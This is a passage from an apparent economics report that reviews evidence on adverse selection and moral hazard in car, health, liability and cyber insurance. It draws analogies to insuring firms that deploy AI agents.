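Records over several years can help separate moral hazard from adverse selection. French law makes a driver's premium rise more steeply with each accident, so a driver who has just had one faces a larger increase after the next. Under moral hazard, that driver should become more careful, whereas under adverse selection the accident suggests a risky driver, who should go on to have more. Cohen and Siegelman report that Jaap Abbring, Chiappori and Jean Pinquet found no moral hazard when they applied this idea to French data. Mark Israel, who followed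 30,000 drivers in Illinois for ten years, found a small amount.

A test that finds no correlation is also ambiguous, because advantageous selection, in which lower-risk people buy more insurance, can hide adverse selection. In a study of American long-term care insurance, Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found that people's own guesses about whether they would enter a nursing home helped predict who did, even after accounting for what insurers knew. People who thought it likely were also more inclined to insure. Yet the insured as a group were no more likely to enter a nursing home than the uninsured, because cautious people, who tended to be healthier, also bought cover.

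### Georgia, Quebec and France

Puelz and Snow (1994), in *Evidence on Adverse Selection*, studied the collision insurance records of 3,280 customers of one insurer in Georgia. They found adverse selection, but no sign that low-risk drivers were subsidising high-risk ones. That would fit Rothschild and Stiglitz's theory better than Miyazaki and Spence's, which allows for such subsidies.

The result did not hold up well. Puelz and Snow lacked some of the insurer's information, including each driver's years of experience and past claims. Georges Dionne, Christian Gouriéroux and Charles Vanasse objected in 2001 that the statistical model allowed risk to change only in a straight line with characteristics such as age.

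To see how a straight line can mislead, suppose equal numbers of drivers aged 20, 40 and 60 have 20, 8 and 8 accidents per 100 drivers a year, respectively. The best straight line predicts 18, 12 and 6. Drivers aged 20 and 60 then seem to have two more accidents per 100 than expected, and drivers aged 40 seem to have four fewer. If the youngest and oldest also prefer low deductibles, the test will show a positive correlation, even if nobody knows anything about their own risk beyond their age.

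Dionne and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,772 drivers insured by a private company in Quebec. The correlation disappeared once they allowed for nonlinear relationships, which suggested that the insurer's risk classes already captured whatever drivers knew about their own risk. This shows how easily ignoring nonlinear relationships could produce a false correlation, but it does not prove that the Georgia result was an error, because the two studies used different data.

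Chiappori and Bernard Salanié reached a similar conclusion in 2000 using French data on 20,716 people who got their licences between 1986 and 1988, concentrating on a fairly uniform group of about 6,000. They compared drivers who bought only the compulsory cover for harm to others with drivers who bought more. They ran the test in five ways, some without assuming any particular shape for the relationship between risk and characteristics such as age. They did not find in any of the five that drivers with more cover had more accidents.

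The material accompanying the 2001 Nobel prize for work on asymmetric information cited this study as a reason to call the evidence "mixed". But everyone in the study had been driving for three years or less, and might not yet have known whether they were good drivers.

### Experienced drivers in Israel

Cohen (2005), in *Asymmetric Information and Learning*, tested this explanation with the complete records of an Israeli insurer. The data in the 2003 working paper of the same title cover 216,524 policies and about 111,000 customers over the insurer's first five years, 1995 to 1999. The insurer offered each customer four deductibles, and nearly everyone chose either the regular one or the low one. The low deductible was 40% smaller than the regular one and raised the premium by 30%.

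Customers with the low deductible made 0.23 claims per policy that exceeded the regular deductible, compared with 0.18 for customers with the regular deductible. After adjusting for everything the insurer knew, Cohen found that the insurer still paid about 20% more on such claims for low-deductible customers, or roughly $58 to $78 per policy. The result was similar when Cohen counted only claims of at least twice the regular deductible, so the difference was not just due to customers with higher deductibles leaving small losses unreported.

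Among drivers with three or more years of driving experience, the correlation between unexplained cover and unexplained claims was 0.06 and statistically significant. Among newer drivers it was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.06. Cohen therefore confirmed the French finding for new drivers and showed that it did not apply to the much larger group of experienced drivers.

Among customers who had just joined the insurer, the correlation appeared only for those who had been driving for at least three years. Cohen attributes this to people learning from driving how risky they are. If they could tell from their general temperament, the correlation should have appeared among beginners too.

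However, there were few beginners, and the estimate for them is imprecise. Its margin of error includes the 0.06 found among experienced drivers, so the comparison alone does not show that the two groups differ.

The insurer also learned about individual customers over time. Among new customers, choosing the low deductible was associated with 0.037 more claims per policy. Among customers who had been with the company for four years, the difference was 0.008 and not statistically significant. The decline was less steep in another of Cohen's models. The correlation was about the same in each of the five calendar years, so the insurer did not seem to be getting better at judging new customers.

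Some of the drivers' private information was their own claims history, which Israeli insurers did not share with each other. New customers had more accidents than existing customers with the same declared record, which suggests that some new customers had left past claims off the form. Customers with a bad record also had a reason to switch insurers. About 70% of all customers stayed for another year, compared with 60% of those who had just made a claim.

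Moral hazard does not easily explain this pattern. A low deductible would have to make experienced drivers careless when they joined the company but not after four years there, and it would have to have no effect on beginners. The movement of people with bad records to insurers that knew less about them is also hard to explain with moral hazard. However, Cohen did not try to measure how much of the correlation came from moral hazard and how much from adverse selection.

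A lack of shared records can also hurt good customers. Cohen's later study, *Asymmetric learning in repeated contracting* (2012), found that an insurer made higher profits on repeat customers with good claims histories. It cut their premiums by less than the expected cost of insuring them had fallen, presumably because rivals could not see how safe they were.

The Israeli results make it more plausible that selection among deployers of AI agents will appear only after the deployers have some years of experience. If insurers do not share claims records, a deployer could also hide a bad record by changing insurer.

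### How often the test finds selection

The six studies of car insurance in Cohen and Siegelman's main table give no single answer, and other kinds of insurance differ widely:

| Type of insurance | Studies in the review that found selection |
|---|---|
| Car | One of six, with two more finding it only for some drivers or some measures of risk |
| Health | Nearly all of 30 |
| Annuities, which pay an income for life | Three of three |
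| Life | One of four |
| Crop | Three of three, though in one a government subsidy explains much of it |
| Long-term care | None of one, though buyers had private information |

Cohen and Siegelman do not think these results conflict, because they expect selection in some markets and not in others. They argue that anyone making policy for a market should study that market instead of assuming selection from theory.

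Private knowledge about health should affect both life insurance and annuities, because people who expect to die young have more reason to buy life insurance and people who expect to live long have more reason to buy annuities. But wealthier people live longer and buy more insurance of every kind, which adds to the effect of selection in annuities and cancels it in life insurance. For AI, the size of the deployer could have a similar effect. If large companies have safer agents and also buy more cover, for instance because their customers demand it, an insurer might find no correlation between risk and cover even though, among firms of the same size, the riskier ones buy more.

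People may also be poor judges of their own risk. British drivers tended to think they were less likely to have an accident than the average person of their age and sex, and drivers with convictions for speeding or drunk driving rated themselves safer than other drivers rated themselves. Insurers can use statistics to estimate risk. A survey of 136 comparisons between expert judgement and simple statistical formulas, most of them outside insurance, found that the formula did better in more than half and the experts did better in very few.

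Learning does not explain every result. In Japan, a study of 21,997 policies from one insurer found no significant positive correlation among either new or experienced drivers, although the researcher apparently had all the insurer's information. In France, Didier Richaudeau used a national survey of 5,703 drivers and found that people who drove more miles bought more cover, but people who were riskier per mile did not. French insurers did not know the mileage, so the high-mileage drivers' choice of more cover would still have cost them money.

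The result also depends on the method. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues later found a positive correlation in a French dataset using a more general version of the test (*Asymmetric information in insurance*). In Denmark, Donnelly, Englund and Nielsen found that the answer depended on how they measured cover (*The Importance of the Choice of Test*).

Insurers may also avoid adverse selection by choosing their customers. *Does Private Information Influence Automobile Insurance Purchase Decisions?* attributes the correlation in its data almost entirely to adverse selection. It finds that drivers who look risky to insurers are more likely to have private information about their risk, and that higher-quality insurers turn them away. A test that used only those insurers' records would miss much of the problem. Hendren gave a similar warning about studies of people who already have policies.

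### A driving monitor that customers could refuse

An insurer can monitor how people drive instead of trying to infer what they know. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars that recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking for up to six months. Customers got an average of 4.6% off their first premium for joining, and their later premiums depended on how they drove. The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

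In the three states that Jin and Vasserman studied most closely, about 15% of eligible customers signed up for monitoring and completed it. In the six months after monitoring ended, these drivers had 22% fewer claims than unmonitored customers. The best-scoring fifth had about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers in that period, and the worst-scoring fifth had about 40% more. The insurer would have needed years of ordinary claims data to see such differences, because the average driver made a liability claim only about once in ten years.

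Drivers were also safer while the device was in the car. Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. Claims were 23% lower during the six-month monitored period. Most drivers had the device for only part of that period, so this implies a reduction of about 30% for a full six months of monitoring.

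This change in behaviour accounted for 64% of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first period. The rest arose because safer drivers were more willing to join. The study therefore separates the two causes that the positive-correlation test confuses, although it measures how monitoring reduces carelessness, not how insurance increases it. The 30% figure applies only to volunteers, and people who refused might have been less able to change how they drove. Drivers also stopped taking extra care once the device was removed.

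The average discount at renewal was 7%. The insurer did not raise prices for customers who refused monitoring, partly because some state regulators disliked any price increase. In the earlier examples, by contrast, the price of the residual pool rose when safe firms left it. Here the insurer and its competitors absorbed the cost of losing good risks from the ordinary pool, mostly through lower profits for competitors.

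By the reasoning of Grossman and Milgrom, nearly everyone should eventually have joined, because staying out would have marked a driver as a bad risk. Several things prevented this:

- **Dislike of monitoring.** Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would have wanted $93, or 12% of a year's premium, to put up with the device. The average discounts in the first year came to about half that. Many safe drivers therefore refused, and refusing said little about how someone drove.
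- **Inertia.** The average customer was passing up $284 a year by not switching to a cheaper insurer. People who ignore savings that large may also ignore a discount for monitoring.
- **Competition.** A customer who faced a surcharge for refusing could go to another insurer that did not ask for monitoring.

Uncertainty about the score mattered little, because drivers were not very averse to risk. Safer drivers also minded monitoring somewhat less than riskier ones, which added to the sorting.

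Jin and Vasserman used a model to estimate the prices the insurer would have set if it had been free to choose them. It would have added only 2.7% to the premiums of drivers who refused monitoring and raised the discount for joining to 22.1%. The share of all drivers in the market who were monitored would have risen from 3.0% to 4.4%. These estimates hold competitors' prices fixed and assume that competitors do not monitor drivers.

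That assumption fit the market at the time but would not fit it now. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, nine of the ten largest American car insurers offer monitoring. Drivers typically get a discount of 10 or 15% for signing up, but some companies raise premiums for bad driving. A few require all customers to be monitored. If that became common, drivers who refused would have fewer insurers to choose from.

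The programme produced a net gain of $13.30 per driver per year, or 1.7% of premiums. Customers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while competitors lost $6.20. Without the improvement in driving, the net gain would have been only $4.80. Better sorting did little to increase the amount of cover people bought, which rose by 0.28%. Safe drivers were already insured because liability insurance was compulsory.

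This suggests that monitoring may help AI insurers more by preventing losses than by sorting customers, at least where most safe deployers are already insured.

Making insurers share data can help them judge risk, but it can also discourage them from collecting the data. Shared claims records would have made it harder for Israeli drivers to hide their past, and insurers get those records anyway. But an insurer has to pay to collect monitoring data. When Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule that made the insurer share its monitoring data with rivals, the insurer cut the discount for joining from 22.1% to 8.3%, because rivals could lure away the drivers it had paid to identify. Fewer people were monitored, and customers' gain relative to the programme as it actually ran fell from $4.70 a year to $2.20. Tests of an AI agent would raise the same problem if one insurer paid for them and others could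 use the results.

### When states hold prices down

When car insurance is compulsory, a driver whom every insurer rejects still needs a policy. American states therefore have a residual market, an insurer of last resort that private companies usually run or fund together. The residual market can stay small if insurers are allowed to charge risky drivers what it costs to cover them. If a state keeps premiums below that cost, insurers have a reason to reject drivers they would otherwise accept.

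Massachusetts and New Jersey both held rates down in the 1980s. By the end of the decade, New Jersey's residual insurer covered about half of the state's drivers, most of whom could not have been unusually dangerous. It charged them roughly what ordinary insurers charged, and built up a debt of more than $3 billion despite surcharges on other drivers. A 1990 law closed the insurer and made insurance companies pay a large part of the debt.

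In Massachusetts, a company could remain a driver's insurer but pass the risk to a pool shared by all companies. At the peak, companies did this for well over half of the cars they insured. They divided the pool's losses among themselves and recovered much of the money through everyone's rates.

Such a market becomes harder to support as it grows. Suppose each driver in it pays $200 less than he or she costs to insure, and the drivers outside it make up the difference. If 10% of drivers are in the residual market, the others each pay about $22 extra. If half are, the others pay $200 extra, and if two-thirds are, they pay $400 extra. In general, the extra charge is the loss per driver in the residual market multiplied by s/(1 − s), where s is the share of drivers in that market.

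Insurers often knew which drivers were risky but could not charge them accordingly, so this was not adverse selection in the strict sense. The rule on prices had the same effect as missing information, as community rating does in health insurance. A law that required deployers to insure their agents but capped premiums could produce a similar result. Careful deployers would then pay surcharges to cover careless ones, and could avoid the surcharges only by giving up their agents.

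### How cars differ from AI agents

Compulsory insurance limits what we can learn about unravelling from car studies. A safe driver who thinks the premium is too high can choose a higher deductible or a smaller policy, but cannot legally drive without liability cover. The Israeli study found that riskier customers chose lower deductibles, not that safer ones gave up insurance. Deployers can usually go without AI cover, so hidden differences in risk as modest as those in Israel might have a larger effect on who is insured.

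An insurer of agents would also find it hard to run the positive-correlation test. A researcher would need about 1,300 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.18 and 0.23 claims a year, even before adjusting for other characteristics. The bookkeeping firms described earlier would each have a costly error only about once in 50 years, so detecting the same proportional difference in a year would take about 11,600 firms with more cover and as many with less. The insurer would also have to price all these firms alike, and few insurers are likely to have that many such firms.

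Near misses could provide more data, as harsh braking does for cars. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a year may produce dozens of small errors that its deployer catches. But insurers know from long experience how harsh braking relates to crashes. They would have to establish a similar link between an agent's small errors and its expensive ones before relying on near misses.

Drivers also change slowly. In the American study, a score from one six-month period still predicted claims in later periods, and the insurer kept applying the discount. A deployer can replace its agent's underlying model in a day, or give the agent access to a new account, and last month's score may then be of little use to the insurer. Frequent changes would also make it harder for the deployer to learn its own risk. This could reduce adverse selection, because neither side would know the risk, but the deployer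 would usually know about a change before the insurer did.

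## The historical record of liability insurance for companies

Drivers and patients buy insurance mainly to protect themselves from a large loss, but a company whose shareholders spread their money over many businesses needs some other reason to pay a premium higher than its expected loss.

### Why companies buy liability cover

The economists David Mayers and Clifford Smith argued in 1982 that risk aversion cannot explain why companies with many shareholders buy insurance. They looked instead for ways insurance could make a company more valuable. Commercial policies brought in 45.8% of net premiums in 2013, according to Seigfreid's *Synopsis Mayers and Smith*.

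Liability insurance can make a company less likely to go bankrupt. Bankruptcy is itself expensive, and the expense is a larger share of a small firm's value than of a large one's. Insurers are also better than most companies at handling claims. Some companies have bought liability cover for accidents that had already happened, perhaps because they wanted the insurer to negotiate the settlements.

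Owners may want an insurer to monitor managers, who can raise this year's profit by putting off safety spending. Bondholders often insist on insurance before they lend, and some laws require it.

Tax can also favour insurance. Suppose a company earns $200,000 a year, pays 25% tax on profits, and has a 10% chance each year of a $1 million loss. If it buys full cover for $100,000, it pays $25,000 in tax every year. Without cover, it pays $50,000 in a year without the loss and nothing in a year with it, or $45,000 on average. Insurance saves an average of $20,000 a year in tax, which helps to pay the loading. The saving is smaller if the company can set the loss against profits from other years.

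Claims handling is worth most to companies that expect many claims, so it attracts riskier buyers, while a customer's demand for proof of insurance matters just as much to a careful company. In the first section's example, a careful bookkeeper had an expected loss of $500 and faced a premium of $3,000. It will buy cover if a client insists on it and brings in more than the $2,500 difference each year, but it may choose the cheapest policy the client will accept.

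### Firms with too little to lose

A company with few assets has much less reason to buy liability insurance. Suppose a firm has $1 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of owing $10 million in damages. It can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year. Full cover would cost at least $100,000 a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for damages the firm could not have paid on its own.

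Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out when such a firm will buy insurance at a fair price. Let y be its assets, L the damages, p the chance of having to pay them and U its utility, with U(0) = 0. The firm goes uninsured if

(1 − p) × U(y) > U(y − p × L)

The left side is the firm's position without insurance, where it loses all its assets if there is an accident and otherwise keeps them. The right side is its position with full cover. With the square-root utility used earlier, the firm in the example would pay at most $19,900 for full cover. A firm facing the same risk would buy cover only if it had assets of at least about $5 million.

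A smaller policy does not help the firm in this model, because a $5 million policy would cost $50,000 and a $10 million judgment would still ruin it. Shavell therefore finds that a risk-averse firm buys full cover if its assets exceed a single threshold and buys none otherwise. If insurers cannot observe how careful the firm is, the threshold is higher, and firms above it buy only partial cover. A firm that is indifferent to risk never buys cover if its assets are smaller than the possible damages.

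Real claims vary in size, so a firm with $1 million might sensibly buy a $1 million policy to cover ordinary claims and legal bills. A firm may therefore choose a low limit because it has little to protect, which complicates the prediction from Rothschild and Stiglitz's theory that careful firms choose low limits.

Weak finances can reverse ordinary adverse selection. Suppose 50 firms have $20 million each and a 1% chance a year of causing $10 million in damage, while 50 others have $1 million each and a 3% chance of causing the same damage. If all 100 bought full cover, the fair price would be $200,000 per firm a year. But the weak firms can lose only the $1 million they have, an average of $30,000 a year, so they would refuse to pay that much. Only the safer firms would buy, and the insurer could charge them $100,000 each.

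The uninsured firms cause 1.5 accidents a year between them, and each accident leaves the victims $9 million short.

The reversal depends on poorer firms being riskier, and Shavell gives a reason to expect that they are. When firms must pay for any harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, those with more assets take more care, and the poorest take none. This difference in care is smaller under negligence law, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. But if the poor firms are mostly cautious start-ups, the pool of insured firms is riskier without them.

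Negligence law also affects whether firms want insurance. In Shavell's model, if everyone knew exactly what counted as reasonable care, firms could avoid liability by taking it, so none would insure. Companies need cover partly because a court might find them negligent even when they thought they had been careful. Deployers of AI agents face a lot of this uncertainty because courts have decided few cases involving such agents.

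A government could require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that either rule may improve firms' decisions about risky activities, but may also shut out poorer firms that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their care, and less careful otherwise. Compulsory insurance would also bring the weak firms in the example into the pool. If the insurer could not tell them apart from the others, the strong firms' premium would double to $200,000.

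### The crisis of 1985 and 1986

Between late 1984 and mid-1986, American companies, professionals and local governments found liability insurance suddenly expensive or impossible to buy. *Toward a Tax-Based Explanation of the Liability Insurance Crisis* (Logue, 1996) reports that premiums rose by hundreds of per cent within months, and sometimes by thousands. Total premiums for general liability and medical malpractice cover doubled from 1984 to 1986, while those for car insurance stayed comparatively stable (Brookings Institution, *The Distribution of the Insurance Market Effects of Tort Liability Reforms*).

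The figures below come from Priest's *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* (1987) and Trebilcock's *The Social Insurance-Deterrence Dilemma of Modern North American Tort Law* (1987), which draws on government inquiries in the United States and Ontario.

| Buyer | What happened |
|---|---|
| American cities | Premium increases of 100% or 200% were common, and some reached 400% |
| Hartford, Connecticut | Insurers cut its cover from $31 million to $4 million |
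| Baton Rouge, Louisiana | Its deductible rose from $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Day care centres | In one survey, 40% had their cover cancelled, and the insured ones paid 200% to 300% more |
| Engineers who clean up toxic substances | Increases of up to 5,000%, where they could get cover at all |
| Makers of small aircraft | Insurance cost per plane rose from $211 in 1972 to $70,000 in 1985 |
| Ontario hospitals | The basic cost of cover rose by 362% in 1985–86 |

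Small firms, local bodies and day care centres often had the most trouble getting liability insurance. Trebilcock explains that they bought too little other insurance to make an attractive package for an insurer. Some cities chose to "go bare", meaning they operated without insurance, and closed playgrounds and swimming pools to reduce the risk of lawsuits.

Insurers also replaced many occurrence policies with claims-made policies. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the victim sues decades later, while a claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive during that year. Insurers often added a cut-off date and refused to pay for harm that had happened before it. Buyers then bore the risk that old mistakes would come to light, and that new ones would do so only after the policy had ended.

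Pollution cover was a new line at the time, much as AI cover is now. By 1983 at least a dozen insurers sold policies for gradual pollution, and more than 40 had formed a pool to share the risks (*Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*). In 1985 two major insurers withdrew and only two remained. Trebilcock reports that 47 companies had to close hazardous-waste facilities because they could not get cover. As Shavell's model would lead one to expect, some waste sites passed to small firms with little capital, which were prepared to operate uninsured and go bankrupt if anyone sued.

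### Priest's explanation

George Priest, a law professor at Yale, argued in 1987 that insurance pools were unravelling. American courts had been making companies liable for more and more injuries, partly to give victims a source of compensation, though most victims already had health insurance or public cover. Priest thought the courts had mainly moved the job of insuring people from their own insurers to the companies that sold them things.

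A company is badly placed to charge customers according to their risk. A driver's own insurer can set premiums by age, mileage and past accidents, but a car maker has to add the same liability cost to the price of every car of a given model, whoever buys it. The car maker's pool therefore contains a wider range of risks than the insurer's.

Suppose a company sells ladders to equal numbers of householders and roofers. Injuries cost an average of $2 per ladder for householders and $18 for roofers. If the company is liable for all the injuries, it must add $10 to the price of each ladder. Householders would pay no more than $5 for this protection, so they stop buying ladders, and the charge rises to $18.

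Priest saw the same process among the companies themselves. Low-risk companies left commercial insurers and joined mutual groups with others in their trade or set up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. Insurers raised deductibles, lowered limits and added exclusions to keep the low-risk customers who remained. For example, a city that had never handled toxic waste would get better value from a policy that excluded toxic waste claims. An insurer refused to sell only when it could not find any group of buyers similar enough to share a price.

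Priest cited a survey of the 500 largest American corporations, in which a quarter had withdrawn products or services because of liability. About 40% of hospital doctors had cover from small mutual groups. Priest also pointed out that injury rates had generally been falling, so a rise in accidents could not be the cause. He argued that courts should impose liability only where it prevented accidents and stop using it as insurance.

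For AI, this argument suggests a problem that auditing the developer would not solve. A developer liable for all the harm its agent caused would be insuring both a bookkeeper who checks every payment and one who checks none. It could charge them different prices only if it could see how they used the agent.

### Why premiums rose so suddenly

A gradual change in the law does not obviously explain a crisis that lasted less than two years. The US Justice Department blamed the crisis on growth in lawsuits and awards. Product liability cases in federal courts rose from 1,579 in 1974 to 13,554 in 1985, and the average jury verdict in such cases rose from about $394,000 to $1.85 million over a similar period. But this growth was spread over a decade, and Logue notes that million-dollar product verdicts grew faster in 1979 than in 1983, yet no crisis followed.

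Priest agreed that the Justice Department had not explained increases of five or ten times in a few months. An unravelling pool could explain them. Logue accepts that this would help explain the speed of the crisis, but objects that Priest never explains why it began when it did. It would also be odd for so many pools to unravel in the same months without a common trigger, since day care centres, aircraft makers and cities were in different pools, each with its own mix of risks.

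Falling interest rates might have caused this. Liability insurers invest premiums for years before they pay claims, so they can charge less when interest rates are high. In the early 1980s they competed hard for premiums to invest. But the prime rate, which banks charge their best customers, fell from 18.87% in 1981 to 10.79% in 1983, and premiums stayed low until late 1984.

The premium increases were also too large for lost investment profit to explain. Abraham's *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis* considers the case most favourable to this explanation, insurance whose claims take six to eight years to settle. Losing an extra 3% to 5% of investment profit a year over that time would justify a premium rise of about 50% at most, but cities were paying five times their previous premiums.

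Some consumer groups thought insurers had colluded. American insurers are exempt from much of antitrust law, and the Insurance Services Office, an industry body, used to circulate suggested prices. In 1985 it announced that "the brutal price war of the last six years is over". Logue thinks the office's influence may have made the crisis worse. But there were more than 900 insurers, and a cartel would gain nothing by refusing to sell to customers who would pay almost any price. Abraham and Trebilcock both reject collusion as a general explanation, though Abraham thinks some insurers with few local rivals took advantage of the turmoil.

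Logue proposes tax reform as a cause, and the timing fits unusually well. Congress was preparing the 1986 reform, which lowered the 46% corporate tax rate and made deductions for future claims less generous. Insurers therefore had a reason to raise their estimates of future claims in 1984, 1985 and 1986, while the deduction was still worth more. Higher estimates would have reduced their reported capital, and insurers with less capital can sell less insurance. Logue presents this as a hypothesis that is compatible with the other explanations.

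### Shortages of capital and reinsurance

Insurers hold capital in case claims exceed premiums, and that capital limits how much insurance they can sell. Suppose an insurer may take $3 in premiums for each $1 of capital. If unexpected claims cost it $100 million of capital, it must sell $300 million less in premiums or find new investors. New capital is expensive, partly because investors know less than the insurer about future claims. Insurance prices therefore rise until profits rebuild the insurer's capital. Economists associate this theory with Anne Gron and Ralph Winter. Winter's *The Liability Insurance Market* (1991) argues that uncertainty and unequal information can fully explain the cycle of cheap and expensive insurance.

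Insurers lost money before the crisis. The American property and casualty industry reported operating losses of $3.8 billion in 1984 and $5.4 billion in 1985, even after counting investment income (Cohen and Whiteman, 1987, *The Liability Insurance Crisis*). A loss of capital would explain why so many unrelated buyers had trouble getting coverage at once, and why the trouble passed.

The theory that a shortage of capital makes insurance expensive has weaker statistical support than its popularity suggests. According to *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (Harrington and Danzon, 1994), Winter's own results for the early and mid-1980s did not match the theory's predictions. Gron found little sign that changes in capital affected prices in years when insurance was cheap. *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* argues that the theory also does not explain why some people could not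 buy insurance at all.

Harrington and Danzon asked why prices had been so low. They studied how much each insurer later raised its estimate of claims from 1980 to 1982, because they expected insurers that had charged too little to need the largest corrections. Some insurers might have underpriced because they lacked experience, and others out of recklessness, since their shareholders could lose only what they had invested and state guarantee funds would pay many of the claims if the company failed.

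The evidence pointed to recklessness more than inexperience as the reason for low prices. Insurers that passed more of their claims on to reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers, generally grew faster and had larger corrections. Harrington and Danzon suggest that reinsurance helped these insurers hide their low prices. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders and have less reason to gamble, had smaller corrections. An insurer's experience made little consistent difference. Claims also turned out worse than expected across the whole industry, so even careful insurers had set prices too low.

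Part of the 1985 increase therefore corrected prices that had never covered costs. An insurer charging $60 for a policy that cost $100 to provide would have had to raise the price by two-thirds to cover its costs, even if no safe customers left. Early premiums for AI cover could also be low because they are set below cost, and an observer could mistake them for a sign that the pool is sound.

Reinsurance best explains the timing of the crisis. Abraham reports that in late 1984, just as the crisis began, European reinsurers cut their cover for American insurers. *Reinsurance and the Liability Insurance Crisis* (Berger, Cummins and Tennyson, 1992) documents large shocks to the supply of reinsurance in the early 1980s, followed by disruption to its price and availability. Its regressions on insurers' profits support the view that these problems played an important part in the crisis. But reinsurers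 may have withdrawn partly because they worried about American courts, so this explanation does not rule out a legal one.

### Legal uncertainty and the comparison with Canada

Abraham thinks insurers had lost confidence in their ability to predict what courts would do. Some courts had held manufacturers liable for failing to warn of dangers nobody could have known about at the time. Others had read policies as covering pollution that insurers thought they had excluded. Insurers then charged extra for the risk of more unexpected rulings. Abraham concedes that this is hard to prove without knowing what the people setting prices were thinking.

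Priest objected that uncertainty should make companies want insurance more. That is true, but his objection doesn't account for uncertainty that affects every policy at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with an independent 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and the total will usually be within about $10 million of that. Now add a 10% chance that a court ruling doubles every claim. The insurer could owe about another $100 million, and selling more policies would increase that amount.

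Trebilcock calls this "socio-legal risk" and considers it central to the crisis. It is the same problem as accumulation risk in AI, except that a court ruling, rather than a fault in a shared model, causes many losses at once. In *A Principled Approach Toward Insurance Law* (2017), a paper funded by an insurers' association, Priest later made a similar point about risks that affect everyone at the same time.

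Priest and Trebilcock both argue that risk had become more variable, but in different senses. Priest's unravelling requires customers who differ in risk and know it, while the legal uncertainty Trebilcock describes can raise prices even if all customers are identical. A Justice Department study found that the ratio of losses to premiums had become much more variable in the worst-affected kinds of insurance. This is consistent with legal uncertainty, but it does not show whether safer customers were leaving.

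Canada offers a rough test, because Ontario had a similar crisis under a different legal system. Judges decided most injury cases there, the loser paid most of the winner's legal costs, and damages for pain and suffering were capped at about $200,000. Manufacturers were generally liable only for negligence. Yet nearly half of the Canadian manufacturers in one survey saw their premiums double and cover shrink for 1986.

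If the expansion of American product liability had made insurance pools too varied to survive, Ontario should have had much less trouble. Trebilcock suggests that insurers expected Canadian law to become more like American law. Trebilcock also thinks the crisis was milder in Canada, where premiums per person started lower and rose less, but calls the data fragmentary. A shortage of reinsurance could have affected both countries regardless of their laws, because insurers in both bought it from the same international market.

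American car insurance remained stable, which is evidence against causes that should have affected every kind of insurance equally, such as falling interest rates. A shortage of capital fits this evidence better, because insurers need more capital for unpredictable risks and might cut coverage for those first. The most plausible explanation is that insurers had charged too little, claims were rising and becoming harder to predict, and the loss of reinsurance then forced insurers to raise prices quickly.

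### Did the safer companies leave?

Adverse selection may have made the crisis worse, but Priest's evidence is indirect. A company might have set up a captive because it was safer than average, or because commercial insurers had cut its limit and doubled its price. Doctors might have formed mutual groups for either reason. To separate the two reasons, researchers would need the claims records of those that left and those that stayed, as Cutler and Reber had for Harvard's employees. Neither Priest nor the critics discussed here made that comparison.

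Lower limits are equally ambiguous as evidence of adverse selection, because a shortage of capital can also cause them. Insurers that were only screening buyers would still have sold high limits at a high rate. But in 1985 and 1986, many buyers could not get their old limits back at any price, which fits a shortage of capital better.

The details of claims-made policies provide better evidence of hidden information. A company that has just discovered a dangerous defect knows that lawsuits are coming, and it could buy a policy before they arrive. Priest explains that insurers needed their cut-off dates to keep out such buyers. A firm that deploys AI agents could also buy cover after discovering a problem, since it may find months of wrong payments in its records long before its clients do. A cut-off date is an easy way to deal with this, but it leaves an honest first-time buyer without cover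 for past errors it doesn't know about.

The recovery is also evidence against a general collapse. According to Abraham, nurse-midwives and day care centres were finding cover again by 1987. Priest replied that the market had softened only because the risky activities had stopped: cities had not put back playground equipment, and manufacturers had not brought back the products they had withdrawn. Many buyers were also still insuring themselves. These are fair reasons not to judge the recovery by the number of policies alone. But 42 states had by then passed laws limiting liability in some way, so it is hard to say whether the recovery came from new laws, new capital or a smaller and safer set of customers.

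### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent for AI cover, because insurers started selling it with almost no record of past claims. Dedicated policies appeared in the late 1990s. Companies also tried to claim under older policies, because these often did not mention electronic data. In 2001 the Insurance Services Office changed its standard general liability wording to make clear that data is not tangible property, and in 2014 it introduced exclusions for data breaches.

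Much silent cover remained. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world, and the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers fought the claim in court for years. In 2019 Lloyd's of London told its underwriters to make clear in each policy whether it covered cyber losses.

In 2019, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues published a study of cyber policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. The insurers relied heavily on questionnaires to judge applicants. Applicants had to describe the data they held and their security practices, but little about the technology itself. Insurers often based prices on a company's revenue or assets, then adjusted them for its industry and security. Some insurers had so little data that they looked at competitors' prices to set their own.

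Then ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, became much more common and expensive. The rating agency AM Best calculated that American insurers' losses rose from about 45% of cyber premiums in 2019 to about 68% in 2020. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130% higher than a year earlier. Insurers lowered limits and capped what they would pay for ransomware. They also began rejecting applicants that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

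Price increases slowed during 2022, and by the middle of 2023 prices were falling. Total American premiums more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, so the higher prices did not drive buyers away in large numbers, although buyers got less cover for each dollar. The market survived sudden price increases about as steep as many of those in 1985.

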